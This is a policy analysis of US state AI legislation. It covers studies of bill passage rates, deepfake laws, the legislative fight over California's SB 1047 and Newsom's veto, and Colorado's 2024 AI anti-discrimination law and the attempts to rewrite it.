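Brennen counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. If the second half of 2026 adds laws in the same proportion as the second half of 2025 did, the year's total will be about 143. The number of states with a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal threats to override state laws may be one reason, but found no clear pattern by party or by how much federal broadband money a state stood to lose.

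The July figure is partial because ten of the states without a new law, including California, were still in session. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that by mid-September Governor Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits. Other bills were awaiting his decision, including one to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

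### Why government bills do best

Bills about government itself have the highest passage rates. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers 386 bills tracked by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as of 20 October 2025, and groups about twenty subjects into three themes. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", which mainly concerns how government runs its own operations, 44 (38.6%) had passed. The rate was 15.5% for "transparency and trust" and lower still for "protection of the individual", which includes the use of AI in healthcare decisions.

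Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills do well because they build institutions and meet little ideological resistance. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that narrow bills pass more often. A bill requiring every state agency to list the AI systems it uses could cover hundreds of systems, yet companies have little reason to fight it because the agencies do the work.

The comparison of rates also looks quite different if it excludes pending bills. Among the governance bills, 64 were still active and only six had failed. Among the transparency bills, 80% were still active.

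| Theme | Passed | Still active | Failed | Passed, as a share of settled bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible governance | 38.6% | 56.1% | 5.3% | 88% |
| Transparency and trust | 15.5% | 80% | 4.5% | about 78% |

Governance bills passed two and a half times as often on the first measure, but only slightly more often on the second. The second measure greatly overstates both pass rates, because legislatures let most bills lapse without a vote, and a lapsed bill stays on the active list until the session ends. The first treats every active bill as a failure, which is more accurate but understates the pass rate for subjects on which legislatures move slowly. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so many bills from 2025 stayed alive into 2026. Calculating a reliable rate would require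 tracking each bill to the end of its session.

### What statistical studies have found

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) tried to work out which political conditions help an AI bill pass. They started from NCSL's list of 181 AI bills introduced between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 (15%) became law. For each state and year, they recorded whether the state had adopted an AI law, then estimated how the probability of adoption varied with the state's economy, politics and population makeup.

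States were less likely to adopt a law when unemployment or inflation was high. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt one, though the evidence for both was weak. The governor's party made no detectable difference.

The researchers suggest that legislators did not want to seem inattentive to jobs. This would fit Schattschneider's idea that a large conflict can push a smaller one aside, but they did not measure what voters or legislators were paying attention to. Other explanations are possible. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also made many legislatures cut their sessions short. The inflation figure was a single national value for each year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed across the country.

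The same study examined more than 1,700 votes cast by individual legislators in 32 roll calls, mostly on final passage. Two people read each bill and classed it as consumer protection or not. On consumer protection bills, the estimated probability of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. The parties did not differ consistently on other bills. AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote at first, but more than average by the end of the period.

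Republicans had an 84% chance of voting yes on the more contested kind of bill. That figure may be high because the bills Republicans disliked most had probably died in committee, especially in states Republicans controlled, leaving no votes to analyse.

Kim (2025), in the Georgia Tech dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, used the text of more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025 and estimated the odds of passage with logistic regression. Bills were more likely to pass when the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, and when they had more co-sponsors. The co-sponsor result is difficult to interpret because co-sponsors may help a bill pass, but legislators also like to put their names on bills that are going to pass anyway. Higher levels of education and a larger state economy were associated with lower odds of passage.

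This last result is compatible with Parinandi and colleagues' finding that larger economies made adoption more likely. They looked at whether a state adopts an AI law, while Kim looked at whether an individual bill passes. Suppose a large state introduces 100 AI bills and passes eight, while a small one introduces five and passes one. The large state is more likely to have an AI law, but a bill has a better chance of passing in the small state.

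Denford and colleagues used a third approach, qualitative comparative analysis, to find combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. They described each state by six conditions: income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, business environment, the governor's party and how its voters lean. Bills tended not to pass in states with a weak business environment or a less skilled workforce. They also tended not to pass in rich states with Democratic-leaning voters, or where a Democratic governor faced a Republican-leaning electorate. In states with a less skilled workforce, bills also tended not to fail, so most neither passed nor failed.

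Six conditions, each present or absent, give 64 possible combinations. With only 50 states, many combinations must have had one example or none. The researchers speculate that technology companies slow bills down in rich Democratic states, but they did not measure lobbying. Their analysis therefore cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that those states attempt bills that are harder to pass.

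None of these three studies directly compares narrow bills with broad ones. Kim's result on sponsors may be the most useful for that question. A bill from a well-placed sponsor has an advantage whatever its scope and whether or not the public notices it, so a comparison of bills that get little public attention with those that get a lot should account for who introduced them.

### How the first AI laws passed

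The laws of 2019 to 2022 show in more detail how legislators make an AI bill easy to pass. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies 19 measures enacted in those years that dealt specifically with AI, excluding driverless cars and data privacy. Thirteen of them, including an Alabama resolution commending the growing AI industry, set up studies, promoted AI or built up government expertise. Only six regulated AI, and the paper traces five of these through hearings, debates and votes.

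Idaho's HB 118 concerned pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether a defendant can safely go home before trial. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. In committee, a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers objected that bias in the software was theoretical, whereas the existing cash bail system was already unfair. The committee narrowly approved the bill. Its sponsor, a Republican, then dropped this requirement but kept another, that the public be able to inspect documents about the software, with no exemption for trade secrets. The legislature passed this version unanimously in 2019.

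The executive director of the American Bail Coalition helped draft and amend the bill and testified in favour of it. The coalition represents companies that insure bail bonds, and these companies lose business when courts release people without bail. No comparable advocate spoke for the software. An established industry therefore used an AI law against a newer competitor, which is one way Melnick's doubts about business acting as a bloc apply to AI.

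The final text therefore looks like a narrow transparency law that nobody opposed. If legislators often make bills lighter to pass them, part of the success of light bills comes from bills that started out heavier.

Illinois provides a rare comparison on a single subject. HB 2557, from 2019, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. The House labour committee advanced it without debate or testimony. Three people had registered support in a House committee, two of them on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce. On the floor, a Republican called it a good personal protection bill. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that employers could use notice alone to justify using the software without doing anything about discrimination.

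Two years later, legislators introduced HB 53, which required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. The bill had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican supporter called it only a small first step. Some legislators still thought reporting was too much to ask of small businesses. The bill became law, though a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Its heavier duty brought more conflict, and the subject had also changed from privacy to race.

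Colorado's SB 169, in 2021, was much more contested. It aimed to stop insurers from using data and algorithms in ways that discriminate, and required them to test their systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two individual agents testified against it or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. The bill became law on a party-line vote because Democrats had the majority.

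The next year Colorado passed SB 113, which restricted facial recognition. The law paused new purchases by police and public schools, and set interim rules while a working group studied the subject. All six academics who testified supported it. The only two witnesses who opposed it were from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Police were divided, with an association of police chiefs supporting a pause. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

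Jacobson and colleagues conclude that early AI bills stayed bipartisan when sponsors described the problem as hidden technology and relied on notice and disclosure. Talk of racial bias tended to make the bills partisan, as did imposing duties on an established industry. One technique, which they call "subsystem shopping", is to attach an AI bill to whichever existing policy area offers the easiest politics. Colorado's sponsors, for example, made facial recognition less of a criminal justice issue by combining schools with policing.

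The researchers also surveyed legislators around the start of 2022, emailing all 7,355 and receiving answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of those who answered, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to.

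This helps explain why notice requirements passed so easily, since they satisfied people who disagreed about anything stronger. But fewer than 2% of legislators took part in the survey, none of them from California or Texas, and it predates ChatGPT. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they can show how sponsors limited conflict but not that conflict killed the bills that failed.

### Deepfakes

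Deepfake laws are the clearest case of narrow bills passing while the public was paying attention. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media, and a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Both made national news. Many deepfake laws followed, including 67 that MultiState counted in 2025, nearly half of all AI laws that year. By the end of 2025, nearly every state had a law on sexual deepfakes, and more than half had one on election deepfakes.

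Most of these laws punish the person who makes or shares the fake, or let the victim sue. In Wilson's terms, the costs fall on a few people, but these people have no trade association, and no legislator wants to be seen defending them. The victims are easy to sympathize with. A minority of the laws impose duties on companies. Texas's SB 441, for example, gives websites and apps 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

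Public attention sometimes sped these laws up. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a doctored campaign video of Kamala Harris, and Newsom replied publicly that he would soon sign a bill banning such videos. He signed several election deepfake bills that September. About two weeks later, a federal judge blocked one of them on free speech grounds.

Congress has behaved much the same way. *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, a guide from the law firm FKKS, notes that very few of the dozens of AI bills in Congress have become law, and names the Take It Down Act as an exception. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April. President Trump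 signed it in May, after Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

The removal rule is a real burden, and civil liberties groups warned that it would lead platforms to take down lawful material. But Meta, Google and other large platforms supported the bill. Its passage shows that a narrow measure can pass despite public attention, but it provides little evidence of how attention affects a bill the industry wants to stop.

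One result from an earlier Brookings article seems to conflict with all this. The researchers found that bills against nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material were the most common kind of AI bill in 2025, but that none of those they tracked had yet become law. Denford and colleagues repeat the finding without explaining it, and say they would expect wide agreement on sexual exploitation. MultiState's count for the same year makes it very unlikely that legislatures were rejecting such bills.

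Timing is the most likely reason. The sessions studied were still in progress, and even in October individual protection was the theme with the largest share of bills still active. The smaller size of the Brookings list may also have mattered, because it had fewer than a third as many bills as MultiState's and could easily have missed deepfake laws that passed.

### Are quiet bills just easier bills?

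We can't tell from the counts whether attention kills bills or has no effect. The lack of objections that lets a study commission bill pass also keeps it out of the news. Insurance associations testified in Colorado because the bill would impose costs on their members. Companies tend to complain about cost as well as breadth. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, objected in December to "overly broad definitions" in state AI bills, complex compliance requirements and expansive liability, and asked for targeted safeguards.

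Comparing pass rates for high-profile and low-profile bills could be misleading. Suppose a legislature considers 100 narrow bills and 100 broad ones. Narrow bills pass 30% of the time and broad bills 5%, regardless of public attention. If 60 of the broad bills and 10 of the narrow ones become high-profile, about 9% of high-profile bills would pass, compared with 22% of the others, even though attention had no effect.

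| | Quiet bills | Quiet bills passed | Noisy bills | Noisy bills passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light burden | 90 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| Heavy burden | 40 | 2 | 60 | 3 |
| All bills | 130 | 29 (22%) | 70 | 6 (9%) |

In this legislature, quiet bills pass about two and a half times as often as noisy ones, even though attention doesn't affect whether a bill passes. Comparing bills of similar burden makes this clear, but a researcher who had only the bottom row might advise every sponsor to avoid the press.

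The burden a bill places on companies can distort the comparison between narrow and broad bills in the same way. Texas's broad law passed after legislators had removed many of its duties on companies. The companion chatbot bills of 2026 were narrow and closely watched, and Brennen reports that 14 of more than 100 were enacted, which is close to the ordinary passage rate.

A better test would start with each bill as introduced and estimate what it would cost companies. It would count coverage in the general press before the decisive vote, record which groups lobbied, and follow the bill until the session ended. It would also record amendments, so that a bill like Idaho's would not be mistaken for one that was light from the start. This is tedious but feasible for most AI bills. But legislatures have voted on very few bills that would impose heavy duties on frontier developers, so a passage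 rate for those bills would mean very little, and the evidence has to come from individual cases.

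## Why did California's SB 1047 pass the legislature and then get vetoed?

SB 1047 is the best-documented state attempt to impose heavy duties on frontier AI developers. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both chambers of the California legislature passed it comfortably in late August, when the campaign against it was loudest, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the pressure on Newsom had already failed with legislators, so an explanation has to cover both the passage and the veto.

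### What the bill required, and of whom

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar ones.

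The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

Under SB 1047, before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and could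 not punish employees who warned the state about one.

Cloud providers also had to check any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it planned to train such a model. They also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's work down. These rules applied to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

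Under the bill, only the attorney general, not victims, could sue over harm. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the model's computing cost, and 30% for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap.

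SB 1047 was not a broad bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, Wiener said the bill would affect only a "very small handful" of developers. Two months later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them.

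Opponents thought this understated the bill's reach. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) warned that startups, small businesses and academics would suffer if developers stopped sharing their best models. That could well have happened, but losing access to a model is different from having a legal duty. The bill's scope was still narrow, and it makes more sense to count the loss as part of its heavy burden.

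### Six months of amendments

The version legislators considered in April was harsher and less carefully drafted. It had no $100 million threshold, and it covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. Before training a model, developers had to determine whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. If they could not, stricter rules applied. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since developers cannot test a model before it exists.

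The Assembly privacy committee's analysts were sympathetic to the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but they found many faults in it. A developer could escape most duties by copying its model to different hardware, because the copy counted as a "derivative". The bill also excluded harms that would have been almost as easy to cause without AI. The analysts noted that this might have exempted a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could have used a knife instead.

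Fine-tuning was the hardest problem. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone else had trained it with 3 × 10²⁵ further operations, nearly a third of the original threshold. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI's own guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could start to change a model's behaviour. The analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety over such a range. Their amendments fixed the loopholes but left the fine-tuning problem largely to a future regulator.

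In mid-August Wiener accepted further changes, many in response to industry. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), the main amendments dropped the perjury penalty and a planned enforcement division, limited the state's power to act before harm occurred, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning also dates from this period. It protected small companies that modified a model, but the original developer still had to take reasonable care over the modified versions.

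Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some safety advocates thought the compromise had weakened the bill too much.

The vote totals below come from LegiScan's *Votes* and, for August, from Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes | No |
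| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, final version | 30 | 9 |

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though the bill had become less strict. The campaign against it had evidently persuaded some senators, but not nearly enough to defeat it. Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, where the bill had fallen six short. California legislators have not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

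### The campaign for and against

In April, 41 organizations were on record supporting SB 1047 and nine opposing it. By 18 June, 39 supported it and 19 opposed it. By the time the legislature finished with the bill, more than 150 organizations and individuals publicly opposed it, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

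These lists are a rough guide to who cared about the bill. The June opponents included trade groups for fuel retailers, land title companies and the traffic barricade business, whose members seem unlikely to train frontier models. Many supporters were small AI companies and research groups that the bill would not have covered either. Still, the growth in opposition shows that business groups could recruit allies quickly once they decided to fight.

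Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August that federal policy would be better than a patchwork of state laws, and Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law but did not expect one soon. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the most active opponents. Its partner Anjney Midha warned on a podcast in June that the bill would set a precedent for other states. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, told Pluribus News that investors had mobilized a network of AI companies and made the opposition look larger than it was.

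The bill's opponents also included some with no obvious commercial reason to protect the largest developers. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, feared the bill would harm open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify. Its president, Mark Surman, argued that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable for what a stranger later did with it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford who was reportedly also founding a startup, thought the bill would hurt academic research.

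On 15 August, eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They complained that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" while neglecting deepfakes and misinformation (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*). Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the Assembly speaker four days later. They praised the August amendments and supported the whistleblower protections, but said the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a law. They also argued that applying special rules to only a few large firms would give those firms more influence over the regulator. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill.

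The bill also had famous supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, backed it, and Bengio called it a bare minimum. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, gave it a lukewarm endorsement. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in support, according to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article. More than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, later urged Newsom to sign the bill.

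The dispute drew national and international press coverage, far more attention than state bills usually get. But that attention came mainly from people with a professional interest in AI or a public platform.

### What the polls asked

Each side had polling that showed the public agreed with it. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed Californians three times in July and August 2024 and found support of 59%, 65% and then 70%. A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, found 78% support among registered voters nationally. The California Chamber of Commerce found that 46% opposed the bill and 28% supported it.

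| Sponsor | What respondents read about the proposal | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, third poll | Companies must test advanced AI for safety, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take appropriate precautions | 70% |
| Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill | Companies must test AI models for safety risks | 77% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency decides how companies develop AI, small startups risk fines of tens of millions of dollars, and firms may leave California | 28% |

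The AI Policy Institute's and the Chamber's poll results differ by 42 points. Their samples may explain a little of the gap, but how they described the bill must explain most of it. The Chamber's description was misleading, because small startups rarely spend $100 million on one training run. The Institute's was closer to the text but left out every argument against the bill, and few people will object to "appropriate precautions" when they aren't told of any drawbacks.

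The figures suggest that in a real public fight, supporters might have talked about catastrophe and responsibility, and opponents about small startups and lost jobs, much as business groups did in the Swiss inheritance tax campaign. These polls measured support, not salience, so they give Newsom's critics good evidence that he vetoed a popular bill, but little evidence that the veto put him at political risk.

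### What Newsom said

Newsom began his case in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large model performed them.

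These objections seem to conflict. Covering small models would have brought in many more companies, including the startups that opponents wanted to protect, whereas exempting basic functions would have narrowed the bill. The best way to reconcile them is to regulate risky uses regardless of model size, which appears to be what Newsom wanted. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition organized by the technology trade group NetChoice, similarly objected that the bill regulated development instead of misuse.

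Supporters replied that a rule about how AI is used works on a hospital or an employer, but someone who wants help building a weapon will ignore it. In that case only the developer can prevent the harm, and the danger depends on what the model can do, even if most customers use it to write emails. Kohler notes that Wiener also pointed to other bills that addressed the everyday harms critics wanted to put first.

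Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols. He also wrote that California might be right to act alone if Congress did not, rejecting the argument by OpenAI and several members of Congress that only the federal government should regulate these risks.

Senator Scott Wiener called Newsom's veto message contradictory. His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, adds that he would have welcomed the same comments while there was still time to change the bill. That complaint is fair, because the computing threshold had been in the bill for months. The Chamber of Commerce had raised much the same objection as Newsom in August, when it called the bill both too broad and too narrow. SB 53, the successor Newsom signed a year later, kept the same computing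 threshold, which makes it hard to believe that the focus on large models was his decisive objection. His objection to the strictness of the bill's duties is a more plausible reason for the veto.

### The AI bills he signed

Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Tony Samp, a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, put the number of AI laws at 17, while Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* counts 19. The law firm Pillsbury reported that legislators had sent him 38 AI bills that session. These sources probably define "AI bill" differently, so combining their counts would not give a reliable approval rate.

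Many of the new laws dealt with deepfakes, including sexual images and copies of performers' voices.

| Bill | Whom it covered | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Publish a summary of the training data |
| SB 942 | Generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Provide a free tool for detecting AI content, and label such content |
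| AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Remove or label deceptive election deepfakes |
| SB 896 | State agencies | Tell people when they are communicating with generative AI |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the very largest models, and cloud providers | Safety plans, audits, shutdown capability and liability for catastrophic harm |

AB 2013 applied to far more developers than SB 1047 would have, but it required little more from each than a web page. The burden on each company distinguishes the signed bills from the vetoed one much better than the number of companies covered. AB 2655 is a partial exception. It put a real burden on large platforms, and technology trade groups opposed it, but Newsom signed it soon after the dispute over the Harris video. He was willing to oppose technology companies on an issue that voters could see and understand.

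### Which explanation fits best?

Public attention is an unlikely reason for SB 1047's veto. The bill passed the legislature amid heavy coverage, while two other bills that would have burdened technology companies got less coverage that summer and never reached the governor. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fines of up to $1 million on social media companies for harm to children, and his bill won unanimous votes until it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee lowered the fines and raised the bar for liability, in line with Meta's recommendations, and Lowenthal shelved the bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan withdrew her bill on algorithmic discrimination after the Senate drastically cut it back. Three bills are too few to establish a pattern, but these are consistent with Culpepper's finding that business does best when few people are paying attention.

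The burden on powerful firms explains much more of the fight. Google, Meta and OpenAI had a great deal at stake and could easily afford to lobby, and they opposed the bill, as the earlier arithmetic on mobilization would predict. But Anthropic and xAI also train frontier models, and neither opposed the final bill. One plausible reason is that the bill would have been less of a burden for Anthropic, which already published a safety policy. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that trains no frontier models, fought hard because it was worried about the precedent and about the companies it funds, which build on other firms' models.

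The two sides also disagreed about how much liability the bill would add. AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024), from a conservative think tank, compares the bill to penalizing carmakers for road accidents. Kohler and Klaus (2024) argue in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. If they are right, the change would have been substantial but smaller than opponents described. Companies would mainly have lost the freedom to decide for themselves what reasonable care meant, and the attorney general would have gained new powers to check whether they were taking it.

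Poor drafting hurt the bill early on. Kohler and Klaus think that the perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language helped make it a target for criticism. Opponents kept warning about "kill switches" in open models even after amendments had fixed much of that problem. Better drafting in February might have kept some open-source developers neutral, but it probably would not have won over the Chamber of Commerce, which said in August that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill.

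Most of the evidence fits the explanation that intense attention from elites shaped the outcome, with little sign that SB 1047 was salient to voters. Newsom heard from companies, investors, scientists, actors and members of his own party in Congress, and said the bill "had created its own weather system". Very little suggests that he expected voters to punish him for a veto. On the earlier grid of burden and salience, SB 1047 belongs with the high-burden bills that voters hardly follow. Companies usually weaken or kill such bills, and they did both to SB 1047.

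Legislators faced the same lobbyists and inattentive voters as the governor but passed the bill, probably because the governor's job is different. A legislator answers to one district and casts one vote among many, while a governor decides alone and takes the blame if the state's leading industry moves away. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto on roughly these grounds and called the industry the "crown jewel" of California's economy. Other Democratic governors acted similarly that year. Pluribus News reports that Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law reluctantly, and that Ned Lamont stopped a similar bill in Connecticut by threatening to veto it.

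Newsom's own ambitions may have mattered too. He could not run for governor again, and many people expected him to run for president. He would need donors for that, and technology executives had given generously to his earlier campaigns. But nothing on the public record ties a donation to this decision, and the donor theory fits the bill's most aggressive opponents badly, since the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz had endorsed Donald Trump in July. Even a governor with no further ambitions would have had reason to listen to the industry, because California depends heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom work in technology.

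## Can a broad AI law pass quietly and survive?

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024, while California legislators were still amending SB 1047. The Colorado law imposed substantial duties on many companies, but there is little sign that ordinary Coloradans had heard of it. Legislators repealed it two years later, before any of those duties took effect. Connecticut, Virginia and Texas considered similar bills, so we can compare four attempts at much the same law.

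### What the law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes a "consequential decision" about a person or is a substantial factor in one. These decisions include whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that completed a list of tasks was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

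If a large property company used software to score people applying for flats, the software's developer would have had to document it for the company and publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination. If the developer learned that the software had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The property company would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact and review the software every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data, and offer anyone it rejected an appeal, to a human if technically feasible.

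The law applied whether or not a company meant to discriminate. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. So the law was broad in scope, and it burdened each company much more than a notice requirement would but much less than unlimited liability would.

### Twenty-eight days in the legislature

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, four weeks before the session ended. He had worked on the text with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator who had a very similar bill, in the hope that other states would copy them. A Senate committee approved it 3–2 on 24 April. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that most sides at the hearing thought the bill still needed work, and that some people doubted it could pass in the two weeks left.

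A House committee heard testimony on the bill on the evening of Saturday, 4 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses. One supported the bill, eleven wanted amendments, one was neutral and four, including the state's labour federation, opposed it. Four days later, on the last day of the session, the House passed the bill 41–22 and the Senate approved the final text 28–7.

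Companies had noticed the bill. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists lobbyist registrations for about 90 clients, including Google, Meta, hospitals, banks, two airlines and a landscapers' association. Roughly three-quarters had registered by the first hearing. Only one, Consumer Reports, registered in support. About fifteen, including four unions, opposed the bill at some point, and most of the rest sought amendments or monitored it.

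The bill spread its costs over many firms, but most of their industries already had trade associations with lobbyists in Denver, so the firms largely avoided the difficulty Olson saw in organizing large groups.

### Why Polis signed it

Governor Jared Polis was an internet entrepreneur before entering politics, and his technology office had asked for a task force instead of a law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged him to veto the bill, saying legislators had rushed it through without identifying the gaps in existing law. The Colorado Technology Association made a similar complaint and added that the definition of AI could cover all software.

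Polis signed the bill on 17 May. In a letter to legislators, he worried that differing state laws would hold back innovation and warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* in The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. He hoped that signing would start a national discussion. Earlier that month, he had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect for some time, which he was confident left "ample time for any improvements" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). The start date was 1 February 2026, more than 20 months after the signing.

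The delay also gave companies less reason to fight in 2024. The firm in the earlier calculation faces a $40 million burden and can spend $2 million to lower a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. If it is 80% sure that legislators will remove the burden before it starts, its expected cost falls to $8 million. The fight then saves it only $1.6 million, less than the fight costs, so it should let the bill pass and spend its money on the rewrite. These numbers are invented, and some companies had a simpler reason to stop opposing the bill, since Rodriguez had accepted amendments. But most still wanted changes. A week after the signing, business groups wrote jointly in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained.

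### Two attempts at a rewrite

Rodriguez, Polis and the industry had agreed to work on changes before the law took effect. Rodriguez introduced their first attempt, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, and a Senate committee voted 5–2 to kill it on 5 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). The registrations in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) show that more kinds of organization had become involved, including sheriffs, rural counties, landlords and school executives. The Colorado Technology Association, which had sought amendments to the original bill, opposed this one outright, even though it would have relaxed the law. A last-minute attempt to postpone the start date also failed.

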